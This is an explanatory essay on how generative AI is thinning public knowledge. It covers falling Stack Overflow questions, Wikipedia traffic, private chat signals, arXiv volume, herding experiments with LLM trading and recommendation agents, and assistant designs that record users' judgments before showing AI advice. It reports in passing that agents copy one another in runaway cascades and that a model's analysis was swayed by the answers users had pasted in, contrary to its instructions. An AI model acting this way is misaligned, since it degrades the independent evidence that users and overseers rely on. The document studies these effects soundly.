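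In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) estimated the traffic Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT, using other popular websites whose traffic had moved with it before ChatGPT's launch. Actual visits were about 12 percent, or about a million a day, below the estimate. The number of questions on 50 popular topics also fell markedly from the same months a year earlier. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the fall in questions at roughly 20 percent. Programming forums on Reddit showed no such decline. Burtch and colleagues suggest this is because Reddit users have stronger social ties, which an assistant cannot replace.

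These studies cover only the first few months. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the yearly totals since then.

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), programmers asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down 99 percent from 109,120 in November 2022. Recent monthly counts can change by several hundred depending on when someone runs the query, but this hardly affects the percentage.

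Questions were already falling by about 15 percent a year between 2020 and 2022, so AI did not start the decline. Many users blamed the site's harsh treatment of beginners. Had the decline continued at that rate, programmers would have asked about 817,000 questions in 2025, seven and a half times as many as they did, so the earlier trend explains little of the fall. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points out that a moderators' strike in 2023 and new rules on AI content make the later figures hard to interpret.

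People can still read Stack Overflow's archive of roughly 24 million questions. In the company's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64 percent of respondents visited the site less for simple questions, while 16 percent visited more often to check the sources of AI answers. The archive is still useful for such checks, but it covers new software less and less.

Programmers may also publish what they know elsewhere, such as in the code itself. *Coding Alone?* (2026) followed individual developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code and discussing changes to it, and found a weakening link between their output and their participation in public reviews and comments. The code often shows what a developer changed, but it may not show what went wrong or which other solutions failed.

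### New knowledge or repeated questions?

If ChatGPT had replaced only questions that people had already answered, the public record would have lost little. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found evidence against this. Duplicates made up only about 3 percent of posts, which is far too few to explain a 25 percent fall. Readers' votes suggested no change in the quality of posts, and experienced users cut back as well as beginners. (The two 2024 studies disagree about newcomers. Burtch and colleagues found that newer accounts became less active, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found only a slight fall in posts by first-time users.)

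Over a longer period, basic questions disappeared fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to grade a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, the share of basic questions had fallen from 33 to 7 percent, and the share of advanced ones had risen from 15 to 54 percent. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in common topics, where AI models had plenty of text to learn from.

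The number of advanced questions may have fallen even though their share rose. Han and colleagues found that the total number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80 percent below its earlier trend. If Python questions fell by the same proportion, people asked only 20 for every 100 they would otherwise have asked. About 11 of those 20 would be advanced, compared with 15 of the 100, and only one would be basic, compared with 33.

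The loss of advanced questions has since become much larger. If 15 percent of all questions in November 2022 were advanced, as in Python, people asked about 16,000 advanced questions that month. Even if all 969 questions in September 2026 were advanced, that is a fall of 94 percent, which the loss of repeated beginners' questions can't explain.

The public record may lose more from missing answers than from missing questions. A question can prompt a stranger to write down something she learned years ago and would never otherwise have published. An assistant can work out some answers from a program's documentation or by running the code, but others, such as the fact that a particular setting fails on busy servers, have to come from someone who has seen it happen.

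Repeated questions can also contain new evidence. If a hundred programmers report the same error on the day after an update, the repeats are evidence that the update caused it and that many people are affected. In the same way, the second and third patients in Boston turned an anecdote into a suspicion. A site that closes duplicates loses some of this information, and private chats hide all of it from the public.

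### Wikipedia's readers and editors

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to write encyclopedia articles with the same titles as popular, recently created Wikipedia articles. It then compared those Wikipedia articles that the model could imitate well with those it could not, in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's launch.

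After allowing for other factors, activity on the easily imitated articles hardly changed, while activity on the other articles rose. In their first six months, the easily imitated articles therefore lost about 29,000 monthly views and about seven monthly edits relative to the others, though the difference in edits was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. These estimates depend on assuming that activity on both groups would have risen equally without ChatGPT.

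*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) found no general fall in Wikipedia use across the languages it covered. English Wikipedia had 8 percent more visitors after ChatGPT's launch than the paper's model predicted.

Wikipedia's readership has fallen since then. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, people viewed 8 percent fewer pages between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. An essay in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by Wikipedia's volunteers, cites an estimate that monthly visits fell by 23 percent between 2022 and 2025. The essay attributes more of this decline to younger people's reading habits than to AI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, warned in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits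 may mean fewer volunteers.

Wikipedia's rules require published sources, so a doctor can't use it to report an unusual patient. Its editors select and summarise evidence that is already public. Losing them would mainly affect how fairly that evidence is counted and how far it reaches, which is a different kind of harm from the loss of questions on Stack Overflow.

### Private signals in chat logs

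Conversations with assistants may also contain evidence that nobody would otherwise have written down. A doctor who would never file a side-effect report might still type "my patient on semaglutide has lost the sight in one eye" to get advice. If providers pooled such messages, the public record could gain private knowledge even as people stop asking questions in public.

A provider first needs permission to pool this knowledge. A user who lets a company train models on her chats has not necessarily agreed to let it publish what she saw. She may also be unable to give permission if the information belongs to a patient or an employer.

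The provider must then separate what users observed themselves from what they are repeating from the assistant. The order of the messages is useful evidence. If a doctor describes her patient in her first message, the assistant can't have prompted the description in that conversation, whereas her opinion that a drug is to blame may add nothing if she gives it only after the assistant has mentioned the drug. Even in her first message, she could still be repeating a news story or an answer from an earlier chat.

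Sorting the chats automatically would be difficult because most contain no such observation. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 chats about a drug contain one, and a program finds 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 1,800 chats with an observation and 4,900 without, so only 27 percent of the flagged chats would be useful. For 90 percent of them to be useful, the program could wrongly flag only about 0.2 percent of the chats without an observation.

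The assistant could avoid some of these errors by asking every doctor who describes sudden sight loss which drugs the patient takes. If doctors mention a drug only when they already suspect it, the provider can't tell how common the drug is among patients with the condition. Suppose 12 of 60 such patients take a drug that 5 percent of comparable patients use. The expected number is three, and chance alone would produce 12 or more less than once in 10,000 times. This would justify a proper study, provided the chats concern 60 different patients.

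Finally, the provider has to publish what it learns. If it only trains its own model on the chats, its users may get better answers, but they cannot check how many observations support those answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also warn that private chats give the leading companies data that competitors cannot obtain.

Providers have begun to publish some results from chats. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic collected the data with a privacy-preserving tool, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. The company says such data is now concentrated in "a handful of labs". But these studies concern how people use Claude, and publishing what users have observed about drugs or software would be a further step.

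That step could conflict with privacy. A common way to protect individuals is to report only groups above a minimum size, and a minimum of ten would have hidden the three patients in Boston. Providers could reduce this conflict by asking people directly. Nearly 81,000 Claude users accepted an invitation to describe how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. Providers could similarly invite doctors to say whether they have seen a particular reaction, and ask permission to pass on their answers.

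Stack Overflow is testing another way to make knowledge from private sessions public. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces a company statement about a new exchange where AI agents share knowledge and verify one another's solutions. An agent that fixed the programmer's broken function could post the fix there. A program can often test such fixes, so the exchange would not have to rely on agreement among agents, which might share the same errors.

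### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

A dispute showed why people may hesitate to put unpublished knowledge into a chat. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system scientists adapted for editing genes. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

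CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article republished in The Irish Times.

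The similarity of the findings doesn't show how Anthropic's came about. Two groups that search the same DNA databases may well notice the same pattern independently. To rule out other explanations, an outsider would need to see the training data, the access records and the instructions that people gave the agents.

This matters less for the biology than it would for a side effect. Anyone can look for the DNA pattern in the databases, so readers can believe it exists without counting the two discoveries as independent evidence. But if two doctors report the same reaction, a reader needs to know whether the second doctor saw another patient or only repeated the first report.

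If Anthropic's account is right, the case also shows that keeping chats private, which protects researchers from losing credit, prevents a provider from pooling what they know. The Copenhagen team's finding stayed in its transcripts, and the agents spent 21 hours finding much the same thing.

Researchers have to decide what to share without being able to check such a policy. Suppose that an assistant's help adds 5 percent to the value of a project, while losing credit for the discovery would take away half of its value. A researcher should stop sharing her findings if she thinks the chance of losing credit this way is above 10 percent. Her decision depends on what she believes, so even a false suspicion could stop her from sharing.

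People with the newest findings have the most to lose and would probably stop sharing first, leaving providers with many routine questions and few discoveries. One dispute does not show that this has begun. Providers could make sharing safer by letting outsiders audit their access records and giving researchers dated proof of what they shared.

### More papers, but not always more evidence

A researcher can also protect her claim by publishing early. This helps the public record if her paper contains new evidence, but AI has made it easy to write papers that contain very little. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a public archive of research papers, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to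 two papers a month, which it called a stopgap.

Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. October has one more day than September, so submissions per day rose only about 1 percent. One month is too short to judge the limit's effect, especially since co-authors might take turns submitting.

More papers can make evidence harder to count. If a team has data on 100 patients, an assistant can help it write four papers about different subgroups as easily as one about them all. A reader who counts papers would then see four findings instead of one, even though the team has examined no more patients. More papers also leave moderators and readers less time for each one.

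arXiv had already introduced a one-year ban for authors who clearly hadn't checked AI-written text, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). This discourages invented references, but a carefully checked paper may still contain nothing new. Neither rule tests whether a paper adds an observation that readers could not have found elsewhere. Length and scope are poor guides to this, since a one-page report on the three patients in Boston would have been thin and narrow too.

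## AI agents that decide and trade for people

In the cases so far, people read an AI's answer and then decided what to do or write. An AI agent can make that decision for them. In May 2026, the brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts to trade and make purchases (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*).

Delegating a decision to an AI agent is the most complete form of deference. A person who takes advice can still overrule it because of something she has seen, but when an agent acts for her, her private signal counts only if she volunteers it or the agent asks for it. If 101 customers each have an independent signal about a company that is right with probability q = 0.6, the majority of the signals shared with their agents would be right 98 percent of the time if every customer shared hers, but only 75 percent of the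 time if eleven did.

It therefore matters whether agents hold different information. If their owners have told them different things, the agents have separate evidence, which herding would waste. Copies of one model that read the same public data all have the same evidence. They will often act alike even without watching one another, and a market of such copies, like the one described earlier, has little private information to pool.

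### Eight traders and a moving price

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tests whether AI agents with different private signals herd. It repeats a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino on 32 finance professionals, with four language models in place of the people. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each of eight traders gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They trade one at a time with a computer that sets the price. Before each trade, every trader states what they would do if their signal pointed to 100 and what they would do if it pointed to 0. A trader who would make the same trade either way is ignoring their own signal. This is called a cascade decision, and it lets the experiment measure deference directly.

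In the basic version, the price adjusts to each trade, which makes following the crowd unprofitable. The price starts at 50, and two purchases raise it to 84.5. A trader with a bad signal then values the asset at 70, so she should sell. At a fixed price of 50 she would have bought, like Carol in the cascade model.

People still made cascade trades in 19 percent of decisions, compared with 9 percent for the AI agents. In another version, the price moved slowly and following the crowd sometimes paid. There the figures were 12 percent for people and zero for the agents. (The range of 0 to 5 percent sometimes quoted for AI comes from Hansen and Lee's preliminary draft of July 2025, which used three models.)

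These figures exaggerate how much people herd. According to Hansen and Lee's 2026 slides, people followed the crowd in only 5 to 6 percent of decisions. The other trades counted as cascades went against the crowd or came when purchases and sales were equal.

All the agents' cascade trades went against the crowd, because the agents often ignored what earlier trades revealed. They valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so they sold with either signal once the price passed 70. In an example in the slides from the slow-price version, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have bought with a good signal and sold with a bad one. If it had taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at 96 or 83 and bought with either signal.

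This mistake costs the agent money but helps anyone watching, because the agent's trade reveals its signal. When the price was fixed, as in the basic cascade model, the agents used their own signals in more than 99 percent of decisions, although herding would have paid in 38 percent.

Hansen and Lee got the agents to herd by telling them when herding was optimal. In the slow-price version, herding would have been profitable in 82 percent of decisions, and the agents then herded profitably in 47 percent of all decisions. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A general instruction to maximise profit had little effect, as did making the currency worthless or worth a million pounds a unit. A firm that trained its agents to find every profitable trade might therefore make their trades reveal less private information.

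The agents' independence also depended on wording. When red stood for a good signal and green for a bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time. If thousands of customers used that model, their agents would all make this mistake, even without herding. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected.

### Seven hundred agents and a list of songs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about herding. The study adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each AI agent had a short description of a person, including their favourite kind of music. The agent picked four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

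For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents saw only the songs. Sixteen groups of 720 agents also saw how often earlier agents in their group had recommended each song. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs came first in the list.

Agents that saw the counts made different recommendations from agents that did not. By the study's measure, this shift was on average nine times as large as it was for people when the songs were listed in random order, and four times as large when popular songs came first. With popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. Human choices moved back toward the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but AI choices did so much less consistently.

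More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when popular songs came first. The comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with people, which is rough because the people in 2006 listened to different songs and downloaded them.

### Why the results differ

| | Hansen and Lee | Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | A signal with a stated accuracy of 70% | A taste in music, then the lyrics of four songs |
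| What agents see of others | Trades and a price | A count of recommendations |
| Is there a right answer? | Yes | No |
| Agents in a sequence | 8 | 720 |
| Models | 4, from 2024 and early 2025 | 13, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The trading agents also ignored the crowd when the price was fixed, so the moving price can't be the whole explanation. The age of the models doesn't explain it either. Weaker models herded more over songs, so the older models in the trading experiment should have herded more, not less. Longer sequences probably matter, but extending the trading experiment to twenty rounds produced no herding.

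The most likely cause is the difference in private evidence. A trading agent could calculate a value from its signal in one line of arithmetic. An agent facing 48 unfamiliar titles had little information besides the counts, and a song could be recommended only if an agent picked it. Herding fell when Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick twelve songs instead of four, which fits this explanation. A direct test would give the same models both tasks, or give the song agents a private rating of known accuracy.

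*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that capable models herd less. It reports that when large models judged applications in turn, they agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 percent of errors, which it attributes to cascades. But similar models assessing the same application would often agree even without seeing each other's decisions, so the agreement rate alone doesn't measure copying.

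### Can agents read one another's trades?

Decisions made without following the crowd reveal private signals, but something still has to combine those signals. As Hayek argued, prices do this in a market. A trader who thinks an asset is worth more than its price buys it, which raises the price and leads others to revise their estimates.

Galanis tested whether AI agents can combine their private information by trading. Three agents traded on whether a company would reach a profit target. In one version, each agent was told whether a different one of three conditions was true, such as whether sales in a particular country would be high, and the company would reach its target only if all three were true. If one condition was false, the agent told about it could infer that the company would miss its target and could push the price to zero. The median market's price in this case was almost exactly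 right.

If all three facts are true, the agents have to interpret one another's trades. There is a one in four chance that the other two facts are both true, so the first agent moves the price to 0.25. It would have moved the price to zero if its own fact were false, so the second agent can infer that the first agent's fact is true and raise the price to 0.5. The third can then raise it to 1. The median market reached only 0.73. In a harder version, where each agent was given two of the facts and the company succeeded only if exactly two were true, the median market gave the right answer a probability of 0.5, no better than a guess.

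Three leading models from April 2026, including GPT-5.4, did better except in the hardest version. There, their prices tended to end near 0.5, whereas earlier models had been confidently wrong. A price near 0.5 is less misleading to someone who relies on it. Letting agents post comments didn't help, and the comments were much shorter than the agents' private reasoning. Galanis points out that people have a similar limit and seldom reason more than two steps about what others know. But in ordinary trading, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of AI agents settled on the competitive price less reliably than human markets.

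### Why a perfect price would stop people looking

Even ideal traders can't produce a price that reflects all information if information is costly to gather. Grossman and Stiglitz explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If the price already reflected everything an investor could learn by visiting a supplier, no investor would pay for the visit. But if nobody visited, the price wouldn't reflect that information and a visit would become profitable again, so neither situation can last.

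The market settles in between. Some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and others can't tell these trades from informed ones. The price is therefore noisy enough to leave a reward for research. Ellis, Piccione and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibrium Information Aggregation Under Machine Learning*, give the condition for a standard version of the model:

√(precision with the signal and the price / precision with the price alone) = exp(c/r)

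Here c is the cost of the signal and r is the trader's risk tolerance, both in the same units of money. If c is 5 percent of r, the signal has to make the trader's estimate about 10.5 percent more precise than the price alone would. If c is zero, the price can reveal everything.

### Traders who learn from simplified models

Ellis and colleagues then replace ideal traders with ones that use a simple machine-learning method. The method considers three quantities (the asset's value, the trader's private signal and the price) and keeps only the two strongest links between them. If the price were almost perfectly informative, it would be more closely linked to each signal than the value is. The method would then drop the link between signal and value, and traders would use only the price. But if nobody traded on their private signals, the price could not reflect those signals, so it could not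 be almost perfectly informative.

The price therefore stays less informative than it would be with ideal traders, even if random trading almost disappears. Suppose there are five groups of traders, and each group's signal has an error as large as the uncertainty about the value. By the paper's formulas, the price would remove 69 percent of that uncertainty (measured as variance), compared with 83 percent for ideal traders. With fifty groups, the figures are 96 and 98 percent, so the loss is small in a market with many independent sources of information.

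Private information thus keeps some value after trading, which gives traders a lasting reason to gather it. The size of the loss depends on a method much simpler than modern neural networks and a market with only one asset.

### Less discovery and more sharing

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) studies what happens as trading AI gets better at analysing public data. Every investor has the same public data and a private clue. Better analysis of the public data means the clues add less, so investors trade less on their private clues.

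Suppose public analysis leaves an investor's estimate of a company's condition with a variance of 1, her own clue has an error variance of 1, and luck adds a variance of 1 to the payoff. If we leave aside what she learns from the price, she gives the clue a weight of one half. If a better AI halves the variance left by public analysis, the weight falls to one third. Her trades then respond 25 percent less to the clue, even though she is more certain overall and takes larger positions.

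The price then contains less new information, but it also conveys the AI's analysis to people who could not have done it themselves. As advanced AI spread in Shimao's numerical market, the price added about 13 percent less to the best public analysis, while a less capable observer could learn about 36 percent more from it. In markets of trained neural networks, seeing the price became 6.8 percent less useful to an advanced forecaster and 12.4 percent more useful to a limited one.

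Wider adoption also lowered the benefit of upgrading to a stronger AI by 44 percent in the neural markets, because the price already contained much of the analysis. Investors who did not upgrade added to the loss of private information because they retrained their older models on prices that other people's AI had changed, and then traded less on their own clues.

Evidence from outside these simulations is limited but points the same way. Across 58,807 quarterly company results, current market data reduced a simple model's forecasting error by 0.60 percent and a richer model's by 0.14 percent. In a test with only 50 cases, Shimao also gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol the same company data with different private estimates of earnings. With past returns available, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6 percent less in response to the estimate.

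Shimao's model gives every investor a clue at no cost, so it doesn't address whether people would still visit suppliers if their agents made less use of the findings.

### From prices to public belief

Shimao's two effects should carry over to public belief, because they come from forecasting and not from the profit motive. A better AI assistant may give less weight to what a doctor saw in one patient, while giving other people analysis they could never have done themselves. Giving her observation less weight is appropriate only if the answer is already in the medical literature, and for a new side effect it can't be there yet.

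Public belief lacks the protection against cascades that a moving price gives a market. Each purchase makes the next one more expensive, but the hundredth doctor can write "no known link" as easily as the first. Public belief also lacks the correction that Grossman and Stiglitz describe, in which a discovery becomes more profitable as the price becomes less informative. The Boston doctors had professional reasons to investigate, but their reward did not grow as the public record got worse. An investor who learned of a side effect could bet against the drug company's shares, but the price might hardly move if the side effect affects only 1 in 10,000 users.

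Money also seems to discipline agents mainly through their owners, who can replace an agent that loses money. Changing the stakes hardly affected the agents themselves in Hansen and Lee's experiment. But an owner may never find out if her agent repeats a false claim about a drug.

The song experiment is probably the better guide to public belief, since people often know how many others accept a claim but lack clear evidence of their own. Counts can mislead even agents that don't copy everything they see. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but shared one far more often when 20 of 100 had. Relying on the count makes sense if the 20 contacts judged the post independently, but not if they were copies of one model that had read the same source.

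## Assistant designs that keep users' own judgments visible

The number of people who accept a claim shows little about the evidence each of them saw. An assistant could record more of that evidence because people consult it while forming their judgments. The table lists six designs and the conditions for pooling knowledge that each mainly protects.

| Design | What it mainly protects | Main cost to the user |
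|---|---|---|
| Record the user's judgment before showing the AI's | Acquisition and expression | Time and effort |
| Vary the AI's answers across users | Fair counting | Inconsistent advice |
| Show several AI opinions | Expression and fair counting | More reading, and confusion when opinions split evenly |
| Send divided cases to an expert | Reach, because a contrary view gets to someone who can act on it | Delay, and the expert's time |
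| Show sources and how many are independent | Fair counting | Effort of checking |
| Ask users what they have observed | Acquisition, expression and reach | Extra questions |

### A judgment before the answer

In the first design, the assistant asks for the user's own answer and confidence and stores them before showing its own answer. A doctor may write "probably linked", read the assistant's "no known link" and change her mind. Her first answer stays on record and still shows which way her patient's evidence pointed, so a reader can count that evidence just as if she had published what she saw.

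The assistant must also hide other users' answers until she has written hers, or a cascade could start among the first judgments. It should accept "I don't know" as an answer, since people rarely say this after seeing AI advice. Many products instead give AI advice first. As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, search engines and workplace software may show suggestions before users have formed a view.

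*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their conclusion, key evidence and confidence before the interface shows them the AI's output. A reader could use the recorded evidence to check whether two accountants had relied on the same document. The paper leaves open whether the procedure would reduce harmful reliance on AI or make people cling to a wrong first view.

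*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the best medical evidence on timing, a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. The physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who first wrote their own answers scored 82 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Without AI, the average was 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 percent better. Writing an answer first also took about one minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among physicians who followed the instructions.

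Recording first answers may therefore make users somewhat less accurate, but it shows what the AI changed. After the physicians saw the AI's analysis, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A log of final answers alone would not have shown these changes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also used pathology experts' first estimates to see what the AI changed. In their final estimates, the experts gave slightly more weight to their own view than to the AI's, and its advice changed their estimates whether or not the advice was better.

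The trial also exposed a problem with giving the AI the physician's answer first. The AI had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's view, but when physicians pasted in their answers, its analysis included all three of their diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases. This happened in only 3 percent when the AI had not seen any answers. A safer system would generate the AI's analysis first and keep it hidden until the physician had answered.

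Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's verdict may hardly change their final judgments. In the news experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalysed, when the AI was right, the majority was right in 70.8 percent of groups, whether people saw the verdict before or after their first judgment. When the AI was wrong, the majority was right in 32.5 percent of groups that saw the verdict first and 37.5 percent of those that saw it later, a difference of two groups with 40 in each condition.

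The best timing also depends on how long people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), late access to an AI best preserved essay quality when people had enough time, but people under time pressure did best with access from the start. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews experiments on "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to a judgment before they see advice. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions, but three forcing methods failed in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the most effective methods have also often frustrated users. An assistant could limit this frustration by asking for a first judgment only when the user probably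 has private evidence, such as when she describes a particular patient.

### Having a few people decide first

An older remedy, from herding theory, is to make some people decide early so that their choices reveal their private signals to everyone who comes later. Sgroi (2002) studied the effect of doing this in *Optimizing Information in the Herd* and called the early deciders guinea pigs.

Suppose 1,000 people, each right 70 percent of the time on their own (q = 0.7), can consult an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, but 25 of them must decide without seeing its answer or one another's choices. On average, 7.5 of the 25 will be wrong, compared with 2.5 if they had followed the AI. If the AI's errors are independent of people's, the other 975 can combine the 25 choices with the AI's answer and be right 99 percent of the time instead of 90. The scheme then causes five extra mistakes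 among the 25 and prevents about 88 among the other 975.

Recording people's judgments before they see advice yields the same 25 signals without forcing anyone to act on worse information. But people may be careless when their first answer has no consequences, whereas guinea pigs have to live with their choices. A provider could restore some of the incentive to answer carefully by crediting people whose first judgments later prove accurate.

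Just delaying the AI's answer is a poor substitute for either method. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, people who decided before the answer arrived could see one another's choices, so they formed an ordinary cascade. An AI with 85 percent accuracy then redirected everyone who came later. But if its answer arrived after the halfway point, most of the recorded answers still came from the earlier cascade, so a count would show a majority for an answer that people had stopped giving.

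### Different answers for different users

When everyone sees the same AI answer, it contributes its evidence only once, however many people repeat it. Lu and colleagues therefore consider giving each user a separate answer, with errors independent of those in other users' answers. Even a user who defers then adds new evidence to the record by repeating her own AI's answer.

They simulated this with groups of 60 people from the mixed crowd described earlier (q = 0.7, with 40 percent giving the AI too much weight).

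| AI accuracy | Crowd right, shared answer | Crowd right, varied answers | AI errors corrected, shared | AI errors corrected, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 99% | 19% | 99% |
| 60% | 77% | 88% | 55% | 83% |

When everyone gave the stronger AI too much weight, varied answers raised the share of the AI's errors that the crowd corrected from zero to about 97 percent. They did not make the crowd overturn the AI's right answers.

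The crowd does better because it pools many AI signals instead of one. People's own knowledge can still be missing from the record, since someone who defers to her own version of the AI's answer hides her private signal. A cascade also forms eventually, after which further answers add no information.

The simulations depend on the AI's errors being independent, and running one model repeatedly does not make its errors independent. Suppose a model has learned something false that affects one question in ten. Each run answers 22 percent of those questions correctly and 92 percent of the others, for an overall accuracy of 85 percent. The majority answer from 60 runs would be wrong on almost all the affected questions and right on almost all the others, so its accuracy would be 90 percent, and more runs would not raise it.

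Random variation removes random mistakes, but it cannot supply evidence that the model never had, such as the patients in Boston. Models that use different data or retrieve different documents would help more. However, models from different companies share many errors, so three leading ones provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent opinions.

Variation need not make the average user's answer worse if all the versions are equally accurate, but two patients with the same symptoms may get different advice. Everett and colleagues saw their AI give physicians different diagnoses for the same case, and considered this a problem because medicine needs consistency.

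### Several AI opinions at once

An assistant could instead show every user the same set of differing opinions. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this in an online experiment with 348 people. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone would want a second date. They recorded an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs and then answered again. Each AI was right in 70 percent of cases.

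In two of the tasks, accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 percent in the dating task. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one in any task.

The next table shows how often participants who disagreed with the majority of five advisers switched to its answer.

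| How the advisers split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting opinion significantly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task. After a 3–2 split, people were no more accurate than before the advice, and their confidence fell significantly in two of the tasks.

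Participants were most likely to abandon a right answer when all three advisers contradicted it. In the income task, they kept such answers 21 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when one adviser agreed with them. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

Some of this switching was sensible. If three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent errors, they are right 93 percent of the time when they all agree, but a 2–1 majority is right only 70 percent of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that participants both used agreement as evidence and felt pressure to conform. But the advisers were not independent, because they were decision trees (simple sets of if-then rules) from one larger model, which the researchers had trained on the same 500 cases.

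A display of several AIs should therefore include dissenting opinions and show how often the models are wrong together. Without that information, three similar models look like three independent sources. All the participants recorded their own judgment first, so the experiment doesn't show how people who hadn't yet taken a position would react to a unanimous panel.

### Experts for divided cases

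Lu and colleagues suggest treating a slow cascade as a warning that the AI may be wrong. In their model, when q = 0.7 and the AI's accuracy is below 0.7, the first person to ignore her own signal is on average at position 2.6 in the queue if the AI is right and 3.2 if it is wrong.

The gap comes from people who contradict the AI. The first person contradicts it 30 percent of the time when it is right and 70 percent when it is wrong. If every such case goes to an expert who never errs, the crowd keeps all of the AI's right answers and corrects 70 percent of its wrong ones. This is about the best result in the simulations. Waiting for a longer delay doesn't give a clearer warning, because if the second person sides with the AI, her signal cancels the first person's and the process starts over.

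This method relies heavily on the expert when the AI is weak. If the AI is 60 percent accurate, 46 percent of questions go to the expert. The method fails when people trust the AI too much, because the first person repeats its answer and nobody calls the expert. In the mixed crowd described above, with an AI that was 85 percent accurate, only 13 percent of groups triggered a review, and the crowd corrected only 31 percent of the AI's errors. The assistant could avoid this failure by comparing its answer with the user's recorded first judgment and triggering a review if they differ, even if the user then defers.

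In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) evaluated a similar procedure, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. Using more than 41,000 human judgments from ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and news headlines, they calculated that the procedure would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice.

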